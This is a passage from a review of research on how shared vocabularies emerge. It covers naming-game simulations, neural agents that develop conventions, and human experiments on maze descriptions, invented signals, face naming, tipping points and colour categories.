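In runs on the pictures, the average lexicon first grew to about 90 words and then shrank, the same rise and fall as in Loetzsch's naming game. Other runs on the pictures interfered with the agents' sensors.

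| Condition | Communicative success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has its own permanent calibration errors | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Readings vary randomly each time | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| The random variation is ten times as large | 87.0% | 46.6% |
| Each agent has a random half of the sensors from the start | 85.6% | 59.0% |
| Each agent loses a random half of its sensors midway | 90.0% | 66.6% |

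Constant sensor errors do no harm because agents never compare readings. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still separates hot from cold, and the agent using it stores a different number under the same word. The agents that lost half their sensors midway did better than agents that never had those sensors, so a convention can outlast some of the abilities that helped create it.

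When agents moved from pictures to wines, their success fell to zero and then recovered as they invented new words. When they were tested again on the pictures, they did as well as before. A lexicon that stores each concept separately makes this easy, because learning about wine doesn't have to overwrite anything about shapes.

The scores are near perfect partly because the task is easier than the one in the Talking Heads experiment. The program gives the agents each object as a ready-made row of numbers, so two agents can't disagree about how many objects there are, and pointing always identifies the right one.

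### Neural networks that speak and listen

A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a separate entry for each concept. Training changes many of these parameters slightly at a time. Most neural simulations of language have departed from the naming game by using only two agents, having some agents only speak and others only listen, or passing internal information between agents. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) avoided all three in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the model with Gaussian concepts.

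Each agent has two small neural networks. One turns an object into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a symbol. The more closely the two lists match, the better the symbol fits the object. When speaking, the agent scores each symbol by how much better it fits the object it is describing than the other objects in view, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one symbol at random. When listening, it chooses the object that best fits the symbol. Both roles use the same parameters, so what an agent learns by listening also changes how it speaks.

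After every interaction, each agent adjusts its own parameters:

- The speaker makes the symbol it used more probable if the hearer understood, and changes nothing if not.
- The hearer, which always learns what the topic was, brings the symbol and the topic closer together.
- The hearer also makes itself more likely to say that symbol for that topic in the same scene. This is the imitation rule.

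Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one symbol more likely makes the others less likely. This has much the same effect as lateral inhibition, without a separate rule for it.

Toquebiau and colleagues used four collections of images: colour patches, photographs of everyday objects, celebrity faces and everyday scenes. For the last two, an existing vision model turned each picture into 384 numbers, so the agents did not have to learn to process raw images. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. One population of ten agents trained for two million interactions, and a second population of ten had five permanent speakers and five permanent hearers.

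| Images | Objects in view | Success, both roles | Agreement, both roles | Success, fixed roles | Agreement, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 3 | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Everyday objects | 2 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Faces | 10 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyday scenes | 10 | 96.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 10.1% |

With fixed roles, the agents understood one another without sharing a language. Each hearer learned every speaker's private code, and speakers had no reason to change their codes because they never had to listen. On the faces, this population needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with 500,000 when agents took both roles. The imitation rule raised agreement among the fixed speakers only from 14% to 19%. Hurford's finding that two-way learners do better than learners with separate skills therefore holds for neural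 agents too, and here a common vocabulary formed only when agents both spoke and listened.

Among agents that took both roles, imitation raised agreement on the everyday objects from 54% to 94%, but slightly lowered success on three of the four collections. A more uniform language was also easier to learn. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a population of 100 that had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 to understand one that had trained with strong imitation.

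Neural networks usually learn from batches of dozens or hundreds of examples. When two agents held 10, 100 or 500 conversations before updating, success and agreement both fell, and larger batches lowered them further. Toquebiau and colleagues suggest this happens because the agents learn too rarely and adapt too much to one partner.

Larger populations did nearly as well. With about 100,000 interactions per agent on the everyday objects, success was 99.0% for ten agents, 97.4% for 100 and 95.9% for 1,000, while agreement stayed between 91% and 92%. However, the agents needed few words when they saw only two objects at a time, and about four symbols covered 95% of what ten agents said. With ten faces in view they used about 36 symbols, which resembled the bundles of features in the QRIO experiment. One symbol went with smiling, young and blond people, and another with grey-haired men.

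### Why a network cannot simply add a word

Toquebiau and colleagues list the fixed vocabulary as a limitation. Every agent starts with the same 100 symbols and cannot add more. Invention happens only "by default", because each network's random initial parameters give it random preferences among the symbols.

When an agent stores its lexicon as a list, inventing a word adds a row and leaves the other rows unchanged. A hearer can immediately detect a word form it has never met, because the form isn't in its list.

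A neural network has no clear sign that it lacks a word, because it gives every symbol some score for every object. A speaker can therefore always choose a symbol, and a hearer can always interpret it. A designer would have to decide how low the best score must be before the agent counts as having no word. The agents with Gaussian concepts invent a word when none of their existing words fits the topic better than it fits the other objects, and a network could use a similar test.

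Adding the symbol is harder because it needs new parameters, and random ones give it an accidental fit with every object. Suppose a speaker uses its favourite symbol 90% of the time for some topic, and a new symbol happens to get the same score. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the favourite's share falls to 0.9/1.9, or 47%, although nobody has ever used the new symbol. Training could correct this, but it adjusts parameters that all the symbols share, so learning one word can disturb others. The hearer also needs a place for the new form in its own network, and all the agents have to treat that form as the same symbol.

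Open invention may still be possible in this model. The speaker scores each symbol separately, so adding a row to its table for a new symbol would not require rebuilding the whole network. Toquebiau and colleagues propose letting the vocabulary grow during a run as a next step.

Until then, the results for 1,000 agents leave out much of the problem that physicists studied in the minimal naming game. In that game, the number of rival forms grows with the population, whereas here it can't exceed 100, however many agents take part.

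## Experiments with people

The simulated agents follow rules that programmers wrote, so their agreement cannot show which rules people follow. To find out, researchers have put people in situations where their existing words are little use. Psychologists began doing this several years before the first naming game, with pairs of people who simply talked to each other.

### Describing a maze

In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of Glasgow students play a co-operative computer game. The players sat in separate rooms, each looking at a maze of boxes joined by paths. Each had to move a marker to a goal, but could see only their own marker and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths. A blocked player's partner could open the gates by moving onto a "switch" box, but only the blocked player's screen showed where the switches were. The players therefore had to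 keep telling each other where they were.

English has no standard way to name a box in a maze. Over 56 games, the players produced 1,396 descriptions, which Garrod and Anderson sorted into four types. Here is how each type would pick out the same box:

| Type | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | from the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Co-ordinate | C4 | 23.4% |
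| Line | third line from the bottom, third box from the right | 22.5% |
| Figural | the top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

Partners quickly came to describe the maze in the same way. Among the 20 pairs compared over two games, partners favoured the same type of description in 10 pairs in the first game and 19 in the second. Fewer than a third of the pairs would have matched by chance. A game contained about 25 descriptions, so nearly all the pairs agreed within their first 50 or so.

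Unlike Russell's speechless elders, these students had a language to negotiate in, but they rarely came to share a scheme by discussing it. Players openly negotiated a scheme in only 15 games. In nine of these, they had already finished an entire game before negotiating, and in the other six they had given seven descriptions on average. Only 59% of their later descriptions in that game followed the scheme they had agreed on.

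Garrod and Anderson proposed that speakers follow a rule called output/input co-ordination, describing things in the same way they had to interpret their partner's last description. This is close to Kaplan's rule of saying whatever one last heard, which lets two speakers agree almost at once but works poorly in a large population.

Strict copying would also prevent players from improving their schemes, but the students did improve theirs. Among the 36 players with a clear favourite in both games, the number favouring figural descriptions fell from 9 in the first game to 2 in the second, while the number favouring co-ordinates rose from 4 to 11. Garrod and Anderson suggest that in some pairs one player led, changing the scheme and correcting the partner, while the other followed. Agents in a naming game do not take on separate roles like these.

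The players also avoided using one expression in two senses. Six pairs used "the second row" without saying which end they were counting from, so for them "row" meant a numbered row. To refer to a row at the edge of the maze, four of these pairs switched to "line", as in "the bottom line", and two said "first row" or "last row". Spike and colleagues found that simulated populations need some bias against ambiguous forms, and the players showed one without being instructed to.

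Some ambiguity can go unnoticed, though. In a grid of five rows and five columns, "C3" is the middle box whichever corner the players count from. Two players with different schemes could use it successfully without discovering that their schemes differ, just as the Talking Heads agents could use "lu" for both "left" and "low".

Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, used the same game to compare pairs who always played together with a community whose members changed partners. According to Bachwerk and Vogel, people in the community had more variants to draw on and benefited from them. Bachwerk and Vogel's simulated agents also met more variants but did not benefit.

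### Inventing signals

Unlike the maze players, the players in Galantucci's *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (2005) could not fall back on English. Two players at different sites controlled figures in a video game with four rooms, each marked with a different icon. The figures started in different rooms, and the players had to bring them together with at most one move each. Without communication, they would succeed half the time. They gained two points for a win, lost four for a failure and lost one for every minute that passed, so guessing lowered their score.

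Nobody told the players to communicate, and they could do so only by drawing with a stylus on a small pad. The trace drifted steadily downwards however they moved the stylus, and it soon faded, so letters, numbers and most pictures were unrecognisable.

Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score, after 76 minutes on average. Galantucci then had them play for five minutes without the pad and five with it. The eight pairs in this comparison lost 16.5 points on average without the pad and gained 22.5 with it, so their success depended on their signals.

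The pairs learned what signals meant in two ways, which match two kinds of simulation. Four pairs used naming. When both figures were in the same room, one player would draw a sign and perhaps bump their figure against the icon on the floor. Some pairs toured all four rooms this way before continuing the game. The other six pairs inferred meanings from use. A player would see a sign, move somewhere, find the partner there and conclude that the sign might stand for that room. Andrew Smith's agents learn in a similar way.

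All four pairs that used naming solved the game within 48 minutes. Of the six that learned from use, five took at least 80 minutes and one never solved it. The players chose their own methods, so the pairs that used naming may also have been better at the game in general.

The pair that failed had a problem with homonymy, as one player used the same sign for "I am here" and "I am going there". The partner proposed several ways to fix the meanings, but the player adopted none of them. Galantucci stopped the game after more than 160 minutes, with the score near zero and one player increasingly frustrated.

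Yet two successful pairs also used ambiguous signs. They drew a vertical line on the left or right of the panel to show which side of the map they were on, so each sign covered two rooms. Context often removed the ambiguity. Because the figures always started in different rooms, a player on the left whose partner signalled "left" knew that the partner was in the other left-hand room.

Hardly any of the signs were arbitrary in the way that "fuzobi" is. Some pairs numbered the rooms and drew the matching number of strokes. Others drew something based on the icons, such as six lines for a hexagon. Signs like these are easier to guess than the random syllables that some simulated agents invent.

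Eight pairs went on to games with nine and then 16 rooms. All eight solved the nine-room game, and six solved the 16-room game. Two of the pairs had begun with nearly the same numbering system but extended it differently. One pair kept adding strokes, up to 16. The other kept its four old signs and built some of the new ones by adding a vertical stroke that roughly meant "below".

### Naming a face online

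Experiments with pairs can show how two people reach agreement, but not whether a population would. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, ran something very close to the minimal naming game with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people recruited online. In each round, a program paired each player at random with someone they could meet. Both saw the same photograph of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it, without seeing the other's choice. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Then both saw what the other had typed, and the program assigned new partners for the next round, which used the same face.

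Players earned nothing for agreement across the group. They did not know how many people were playing, how many they could meet, or whom they were facing. What differed between groups was the network:

| Whom a player could meet | Matching names after 25 rounds (24 players) | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| The four nearest players on a ring | under 75% | 30% |
| Four players chosen at random | under 75% | 33% |
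| Anyone | 100% | 96% |

On the ring, players did well at first because they kept meeting the same neighbours. Some groups matched half the time by the fourth round. But stretches of the ring settled on different names, and no name reached more than 45% of the players. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone started more slowly. In the groups of 24, one name passed 60% by round 12, and everyone was using it between rounds 20 and 22.

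The minimal naming game predicts this pattern, including the ring's early advantage. It also predicts that the random networks would eventually agree much sooner than the ring, but the experiments lasted only 25 to 40 rounds, which was too short to test this. The one group of 96 people agreed about as quickly as the groups of 24, although the model's scaling law predicts that it would need about twice as many rounds. A single group is too little evidence to count against the law.

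Centola and Baronchelli also compared individual choices with the model. They worked out which names an agent with each player's history would have in memory, and players typed one of those names 95% of the time. This test is easy to pass, because an agent that has failed several times holds several names, and any of them counts as a fit. Once a group has agreed, nearly every choice fits this model and would fit most others too.

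People clearly differed from the model in how many names they invented. Only about half the agents in the model invent a name, but every group that could type freely produced more names than it had players, sometimes more than twice as many. This was partly because both partners had to type something in the first round, so every player had to propose a name. But some players must also have tried several names, since the total exceeded the number of players. The results were much the same in two further trials, where players chose from a fixed list of ten names.

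After the game, all players in groups that had agreed on a name could report it, but none knew how many people were using it. Barr had argued from simulations that a convention can form without common knowledge, and these groups are the closest human example of this.

### Why larger groups can agree more easily

In the minimal naming game, all forms are equally likely to be invented. But when many people see the same odd shape, a few descriptions will occur to a lot of them and most will occur to one or two.

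Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied how group size affects the way people name ambiguous images. They started from the anthropological puzzle that individuals vary widely in how they sort unfamiliar things, yet large societies with no contact often arrive at very similar categories. According to a summary on the software blog The Shape of Code, larger groups in the experiment settled on a few shared names, while small groups rarely converged and used many different ones. The researchers' explanation was that people in a larger group encounter the common names more often than the rare ones, so a common name is more likely to reach a tipping point.

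Suppose, for example, that one person in ten would spontaneously call an image "crab". In a group of six, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that nobody does, so whether the name is available is a matter of luck. In a group of 50, that chance is about 0.5%, and on average five people propose the name. Separate large groups therefore start with much the same popular names.

In simulations where agents never invent the same word twice, a larger population only adds competing words. In a larger group of people, more members can also suggest the same few words.

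### Overturning an established name

In the minimal naming game, about 10% of agents that always use one name can convert everyone else. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people behave this way. The researchers put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and had them name a face as before, but any two members of a group could be paired. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who typed the same alternative name in every remaining round.

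The groups came in five matched pairs, each with one group whose committed minority was below 25% and one whose minority was at least 25%. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. The largest minority to fail made up 21% of its group. In every group at 25% or more, a majority adopted the new name. Minorities of 25% to 27% persuaded between 72% and 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% persuaded all of them. In one matched pair, the group that adopted the new name had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

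Ten groups are too few to determine the threshold precisely. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) also report in *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* that they set the length of each game in advance, so the confederates had less time when a group was slow to agree on its first name. According to their model, the threshold in such a short game could be anywhere between 20% and 30%. Even so, a threshold of 10% looks much too low for people in this situation.

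In their model, unlike in the minimal naming game, each agent remembers its last M interactions and picks the name its partners used most, because that name is the most likely to earn a reward. The researchers estimated M from the players' behaviour. Values from 9 to 13 fitted well and predicted 80% of choices. With M = 12, the model's tipping point in a large population is 24.3%.

A short calculation shows why memory matters so much. Let C be the committed share of a large population, and x the share of all utterances that use the new name. If f(x) is the chance that most of an agent's last M partners used the new name, then in a steady state

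x = C + (1 − C) × f(x)

When C is small, this equation has a solution with x only slightly above C, so hardly anyone switches. Above a critical value of C, that solution disappears and the new name takes over. For M = 3, f(x) is x²(3 − 2x), the response of De Vylder's agent with three memories, and the critical value is exactly 1/9, or about 11%. For M = 12, with ties settled by a coin toss, it is about 24%.

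Agents that remember three partners can be tipped by roughly the same size of minority as agents in the minimal naming game. The human players seem to have weighed about a dozen past rounds. The 25% tipping point is therefore not universal, and Centola and colleagues expect it to vary with the setting. They also note that people in real communities are often attached to their habits, but when they gave their simulated agents a bias towards the established name, the tipping point rose only slightly.

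Centola and Baronchelli worked on both naming experiments, and each experiment fitted a different model. The curves of growing agreement in 2015 could not distinguish the two models, and Centola and Baronchelli report that every variant of the naming game they knew of behaved similarly. The experiment with a committed minority did distinguish the two models, because their predictions differ when such a minority is present.

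### Which rule do people follow?

Looking at individual choices is another way to tell the models apart. According to the University of Pennsylvania's news site Penn Today, most explanations of how people learn conventions are that they copy their latest partner or go with whatever they have met most often. Both rules appear in Kaplan's simulations. The linguist Charles Yang suspected that neither was right, because children learning grammar do something else.

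According to Yang's Tolerance Principle, a learner who has made N observations will treat a pattern as a rule if there are no more than N / ln N exceptions. That allows 4 exceptions among 12 observations and 21 among 100. The required majority therefore grows with the number of observations, from 67% to 79% in these cases. The formula has no adjustable parameters such as Loetzsch's step sizes or the memory length M.

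*A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* applies this formula to naming. Once a person's experience passes the threshold, their choice stabilises. Agents with this rule matched people's learning more accurately than imitators or several kinds of optimiser, including Bayesian ones, and better explained how a committed minority overturns a name. In a preregistered experiment, people had to infer a pattern of behaviour from signals with a controlled amount of noise, and the threshold rule reproduced their learning rates better than every other model tested. This is stronger evidence about individuals than a group curve, though an untested rule might fit better.

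All these rules treat names as separate items and partners as interchangeable, but people do neither. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), pairs of people agreed on ways to refer to tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, and then extended their agreements to figures they had never discussed. This effect weakened non-linearly as the new figures looked less like the discussed ones. A naming-game agent that settles on a name for one object learns nothing about what to call another. Agents with Gaussian concepts behave more like people because they apply a word to anything near its typical values.

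*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* reports an experiment in which participants talked with several people in turn within a small community. In the paper's Bayesian model, a speaker keeps separate expectations about each partner and combines them to guess what a stranger would understand. The experiment found signs that participants formed habits specific to a partner and that the community converged. Agents in the naming game, by contrast, have a single lexicon for everyone, so they cannot speak differently to a friend and a newcomer.

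### What participants already know

People in laboratory experiments already know what a convention is, an objection Bachwerk and Vogel raise to experiments like Galantucci's. Whoever invented the first signalling system could not have had the idea of one beforehand, and experimenters cannot make adults forget it. In the face-naming game, players also had real names to draw on and knew that their task was to give matching names.

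However, having the idea does not guarantee that people will use it. One of Galantucci's players long believed that the game was pure luck, ignored the drawing pad for most of the first hour, and then suspected the partner of losing on purpose. The experimenter had to step in repeatedly before the pair succeeded.

Conventions can also form without language. Captive baboons have formed simple ones in a colour-matching game on touch screens, and Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, gave the same game to pairs of people. The convention is an arbitrary ranking of the colours. When offered any two, both partners choose the higher-ranked one. Some pairs could see each other's screens, and some received an explanation of the task beforehand. More information made conventions form later. Pairs who could see each other's screens kept to their rankings even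 though they could have copied each other's choices.

Mohan and Biro then paired experienced players with beginners. New conventions formed faster, but they did not reproduce the experienced player's earlier ranking. Steels's newcomers adopted the established words, but they joined a whole population that already agreed, whereas each beginner here played with one experienced player.

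## Comparison with recorded languages

Researchers cannot rerun the history of a language, but they can compare the vocabulary that simulated agents develop with the vocabularies that linguists have recorded. The simulation does well if its vocabulary resembles real languages in a way the programmer did not build in.

A match between a simulation and recorded languages shows that the simulated rules could have produced the pattern, not that people follow them. If the researchers already knew the pattern, they could have adjusted the rules until it appeared, and quite different rules might have produced it too. Such a match is more convincing if the pattern disappears in a control run without the supposed cause. Predicting a pattern before anyone has measured it is a harder test, because the measurements may contradict the model.

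### Synonyms and homonyms

Bachwerk and Vogel consider a vocabulary lifelike if it has homonyms but few exact synonyms. English speakers, for example, use "bank" for both a riverside and a financial institution, and the context usually shows which one they mean. Agents that get feedback usually lose their homonyms along with their synonyms, while agents without feedback keep too many synonyms.

The closest match to recorded languages comes from Blythe and Fisch's simulations in which hearers knew the topic in advance, and from Spike and colleagues' simulations in which agents inhibited only synonyms. Neither set was designed to produce this match. In both, agents tolerate homonyms because hearers can learn the meaning without relying on the word, which is also a plausible reason people tolerate them.

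A stricter test would compare rates, but the rate of homonymy in a real language depends on how meanings are counted. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification*, point out that it is hard to tell from one language alone how many meanings a word has. The Estonian word "jalg" covers both the leg and the foot, which an English speaker would count as two meanings and an Estonian speaker might count as one. In a simulation, the programmer fixes the list of meanings, so counting is easy. The yardstick therefore sets a direction but no amount, and a vocabulary with a handful of homonyms would meet it as well as one in which every form had ten meanings.

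### Word frequencies

In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. In general, the frequency of the word with rank k is proportional to k^(−α), with the exponent α close to 1.

Zipf explained the pattern as a compromise. Speakers would find it easiest to remember a few words that cover many meanings, and hearers would prefer a separate word for each meaning. Urbina and Vera (2019), in *A decentralized route to the origins of scaling in human language*, built this compromise into a naming game. Each agent's lexicon is a lexical matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each meaning, in which 1 means that the agent links the two. Here is a small example:

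| | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | Meaning 3 | Meaning 4 | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Word 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Word 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Word 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A speaker with this matrix can express meaning 2 with word 2 or word 3. It says word 3, the more ambiguous one, with probability ℘, and word 2 otherwise. If the hearer already links the word to that meaning, both agents delete their other words for the meaning, as in the minimal naming game. If not, the hearer adds the link.

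Urbina and Vera simulated 128 agents with 64 words and 64 meanings, and each agent began with a random half of all possible links between words and meanings. When ℘ was below 0.3, the agents kept nearly all the words in use. Above 0.6, they used very few words for everything. Between these values, the number of words fell steeply as ℘ rose, and at ℘ = 0.52 the number of meanings per word followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.08.

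The match is weaker than it looks. Urbina and Vera singled out 0.52 because the exponent was closest to 1 there, and no rule moves the agents towards that value. They also ranked words by their number of meanings, whereas Zipf's law concerns how often words occur. The two rankings agree if speakers express every meaning equally often, which these agents do but people don't. The hearer always knows which meaning the speaker has in mind, so an ambiguous word never misleads it. The model reduces the conflict between speaker and hearer to a weighted random choice by the speaker.

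Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of how vocabularies form, because so many processes lead to Zipf's law. Urbina and Vera note that Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Ricard Solé had obtained it in 2003 by optimising a single matrix, without any population or conversation. The psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that it also appears without any meaning. If someone hits the 26 letter keys and the space bar at random, and whatever falls between two spaces counts as a word, each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer and multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Frequency therefore falls with rank k roughly as k^(−ln 27/ln 26), an exponent of about 1.01, which is closer to 1 than the agents' exponent.

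### Do speakers of different languages divide up colours alike?

Colour words allow a much better test, because researchers have asked speakers of many languages to name the same colours. Between 1976 and 1980, the World Color Survey covered 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrial societies. An average of 24 speakers per language each named 330 coloured chips.

In 2003, Paul Kay and Terry Regier used the survey to test whether colour names in different languages resemble one another more than expected by chance. They placed the most representative chip for each colour name in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look. For every colour name in one language, they measured the distance to the nearest colour name in another, then added up these distances over all pairs of languages to get a total they called the dispersion. They then rotated the data at random within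 the colour space 1,000 times and measured the dispersion each time. The average was 1.14 times the dispersion of the real data, so colour names in real languages cluster, but only modestly. Some researchers still doubt that colour categories are universal, citing groups such as the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose best examples of colour words differ substantially from those of English speakers.

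In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) compared three ways a population could come to share colour categories, because they wanted robots that could talk about colour. Their agents looked at 1,269 standard colour chips through a model of human colour perception.

| How agents get their categories | Shared within a population? | Shared between populations? |
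|---|---|---|
| They inherit them, and selection favours useful ones | yes, but slowly | no |
| Each agent learns alone from the colours it sees | no | no |
| They learn categories and names together in a guessing game | yes | no |

In the third case, the agents communicated successfully in about 90% of interactions. On Steels and Belpaeme's measure of difference, agents in the same population scored between 0.30 and 0.55, and agents from different populations scored between 3.8 and 6.1. Naming therefore led agents in each population to develop similar categories, which differed from those of other populations.

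Steels and Belpaeme also tested whether the colours in the environment are enough to give everyone the same categories. They took colours from photographs of natural scenes and towns and grouped them with a standard statistical method. The resulting categories differed from one another about half as much as those derived from random colours. But they were hardly closer to human colour categories, with a correlation of 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for towns, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

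In a reply published with the article, Michael Webster and Kay objected that the survey shows tendencies common to many languages, and that speakers of one language differ from each other more than these agents do. For example, one person's purest green can be another's purest yellow or blue. Steels and Belpaeme accepted both findings, but replied that their simulations may represent small groups who talk to each other regularly, such as a family or a team of designers, better than whole languages. They predicted that such groups would converge, but said there was almost no evidence on this.

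Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the agents all saw colours the same way, whereas people don't. Joris Bleys then repeated the guessing game with random variation in each agent's colour perception. The agents' success rose just as it had before, but their categories differed about twice as much. Agents that see differently can still understand one another, so variation in perception may explain some of the individual differences that Webster and Kay described.

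Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, noted that children take a long time to learn what colour words refer to, while agents in the guessing game learn quickly. Learning from many scenes without feedback fits children's slow pace better. Loetzsch's objection that this kind of learning takes too many encounters with a word is therefore weaker for colours.

### The category game

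Steels and Belpaeme compared five populations, far too few to reveal a tendency as slight as the one in the survey. *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) used thousands of populations and the same measure as the survey.

The category game simulation treats colour as a line from 0 to 1 that represents hue. Each agent starts with one unnamed category covering the whole line. In each round, a speaker and a hearer see two or more colours, and the speaker has to pick out one of them, the topic, for the hearer. If another colour lies in the topic's category, the speaker splits the category between them. Both parts inherit the old names, and each also gets a new one. The speaker then says the name that last worked for the topic's category, or the new name if it has just made the category. If the hearer fails to identify the topic,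 it learns the name. If it succeeds, both agents delete their other names for that category.

Agents first divide the line of hues into many fine categories with many names each. When a category splits, its parts inherit the same names, so neighbouring categories often end up with the same name. Agents then agree on a name for each category, and some names spread to neighbouring categories until the line consists of a few broad bands. An agent may be able to tell hundreds of hues apart and still use only about 20 names. After about 10,000 interactions per agent, the bands hardly change, and the agents agree on at least 90% of them.

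The agents share one trait with people, who can tell similar hues apart more easily in some parts of the spectrum than in others. Psychologists have measured the smallest difference that people notice at each wavelength, and two colours in the same scene of the game are always at least that far apart. The control populations use the human average as the minimum at every wavelength.

Baronchelli and colleagues grouped 50 populations of 50 agents into a "world", calculated its dispersion, and repeated this for many worlds of each kind. Worlds with the uniform limit were about 1.14 times as dispersed as those with the human limits, the same ratio Kay and Regier had found between randomised and real languages. Populations that never meet can thus develop similar colour names just because their members have similar colour vision.

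The test has several strengths. Nobody told the agents where any colour category should lie, the control changed only the limits of discrimination, and the measure came from other researchers. However, the survey result was already six years old, so the simulation matched it but did not predict it. The comparison is also less exact than it sounds. When Baronchelli and colleagues varied the number of agents and other settings, the ratio stayed within 10% of 1.14, but a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, is only 12% below 1.14.

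Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, then asked whether other uneven limits would fit the survey as well. They tried smooth variations on the human curve, increasingly jagged curves, a bell shape, and the human curve turned upside down. The human curve and slight variations on it fitted well. Jagged curves made the populations too similar. The bell shape and the upside-down curve fitted less well, though not dramatically. The match therefore supports smoothly varying limits more than the precise human ones.

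The same paper summarises an extended version of the game that partly reproduces the order in which languages acquire colour names. According to the survey's founders, languages name black and white first, then red, green, yellow and blue. In the simulation, agents agreed first on a name for red, then violet, then green and yellow, then blue, orange and cyan. Red, green, yellow and blue appear in the right order, but violet comes far too early. Black and white are missing because the agents see only hue.

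The game also predicts that a small number of human languages divide up colours very unusually, even though their speakers see as everyone else does. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi simulated 5,000 populations with human limits and took the roughly 1,300 that ended up with 14 categories. They calculated the typical positions of the categories and how far each population was from them. Most were close, but a few were many times farther away than the average population. Relative to the average distance, such outliers were more common than they would be if the categories fell at random places on the line. Testing the prediction requires many languages with the same number of colour names, and the survey has too few.

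The simulated populations usually had between 9 and 19 names for hues, most often 14, which is more than the number of basic hue terms in recorded languages. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay listed at most 11 basic colour terms for any language, and those include black, white and grey.

### Words that sound alike

In most simulations, words are random syllables that never change, or symbols with no parts. Real words are less random. "Zad" could be an English word, but few English words begin with "z", and most share their sounds with many others. Across languages, words resemble one another more than the rules for combining sounds require. In *The lexicon adapts to competing communicative pressures*, Keogh, Culbertson and Kirby (2026) tested whether this resemblance could be a compromise, since familiar sequences of sounds are easier to say but distinctive words are easier to recognise.

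In one simulation, two agents talk about 20 meanings using words of eight consonants. Each agent remembers several slightly different versions of every word. Speakers tend to choose versions with common letter sequences, and their errors tend to replace rare letters with common ones. The hearer compares what it hears with everything in its memory and picks a meaning, with closer matches more likely. Only successful versions enter the agents' memories, where they replace older ones.

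Keogh and colleagues measured similarity by the average number of letters that must change to turn one word into another. At the start, this average was about 7.5 out of 8. When only speaking was difficult, the words quickly became more alike, often until a single word stood for everything. When only understanding was difficult, they stayed as different as at the start. When both were difficult, the words grew more alike for a while and then levelled off.

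An experiment with 90 pairs of people produced a similar result. Each pair had two names for each of two objects. The names "zun" and "zan" were easy to type but hard to tell apart when the task was made more difficult and the partner saw only the first letter. The names "mig" and "tep" were slower to type but easy to tell apart. Most people used the similar names when only typing was difficult and the distinct names when only understanding was difficult. When both were difficult, pairs used a variety of strategies, and partners agreed with each other less often.

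Keogh and colleagues also expected common words to become more alike than rare ones, as they are in real languages. In the simulation, this effect was slight unless they added assumptions that favoured it, and in the experiment it was not statistically significant. The correlation is also weak in real languages, rarely above 0.3, so the result doesn't count strongly against the model. But it is also easy for a model to produce a vocabulary whose words are neither completely alike nor completely different. The control conditions show that both difficulties matter, but not that the resulting balance matches that of any real language.

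### Meanings that share a word

Languages can be compared by which meanings share a word as well as by how many do. Karjus and colleagues call this sharing colexification, whether the meanings are unrelated, as in "bank", or related, as in "jalg", Estonian for both foot and leg. They cite a study of about 250 languages in which similar meanings, such as fire and flame, shared a word far more often than unrelated ones, such as fire and salt. Need also seems to matter, since languages in warm climates are more likely to use one word for ice and snow, which their speakers seldom have to tell apart.

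Records like these can't show what caused the pattern, so Karjus and colleagues recreated the choice in a game. Two players had seven made-up words for ten meanings, so some meanings had to share a word. Three pairs of meanings were near-synonyms, such as "rain" and "drizzle". In each round, the sender saw two meanings and sent a word for one of them, and the receiver, who saw the same two, had to choose which one was meant. Every combination of meanings appeared equally often in one condition, while in the other the near-synonyms appeared together far more often, so a shared word for "rain" and "drizzle" would often not tell the receiver which one was meant.

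| Participants | Chance that a shared word joined near-synonyms at the end, equal need | The same, when players often had to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 41 pairs, mostly students | 69% | 29% |
| 53 pairs recruited online | 72% | 46% |

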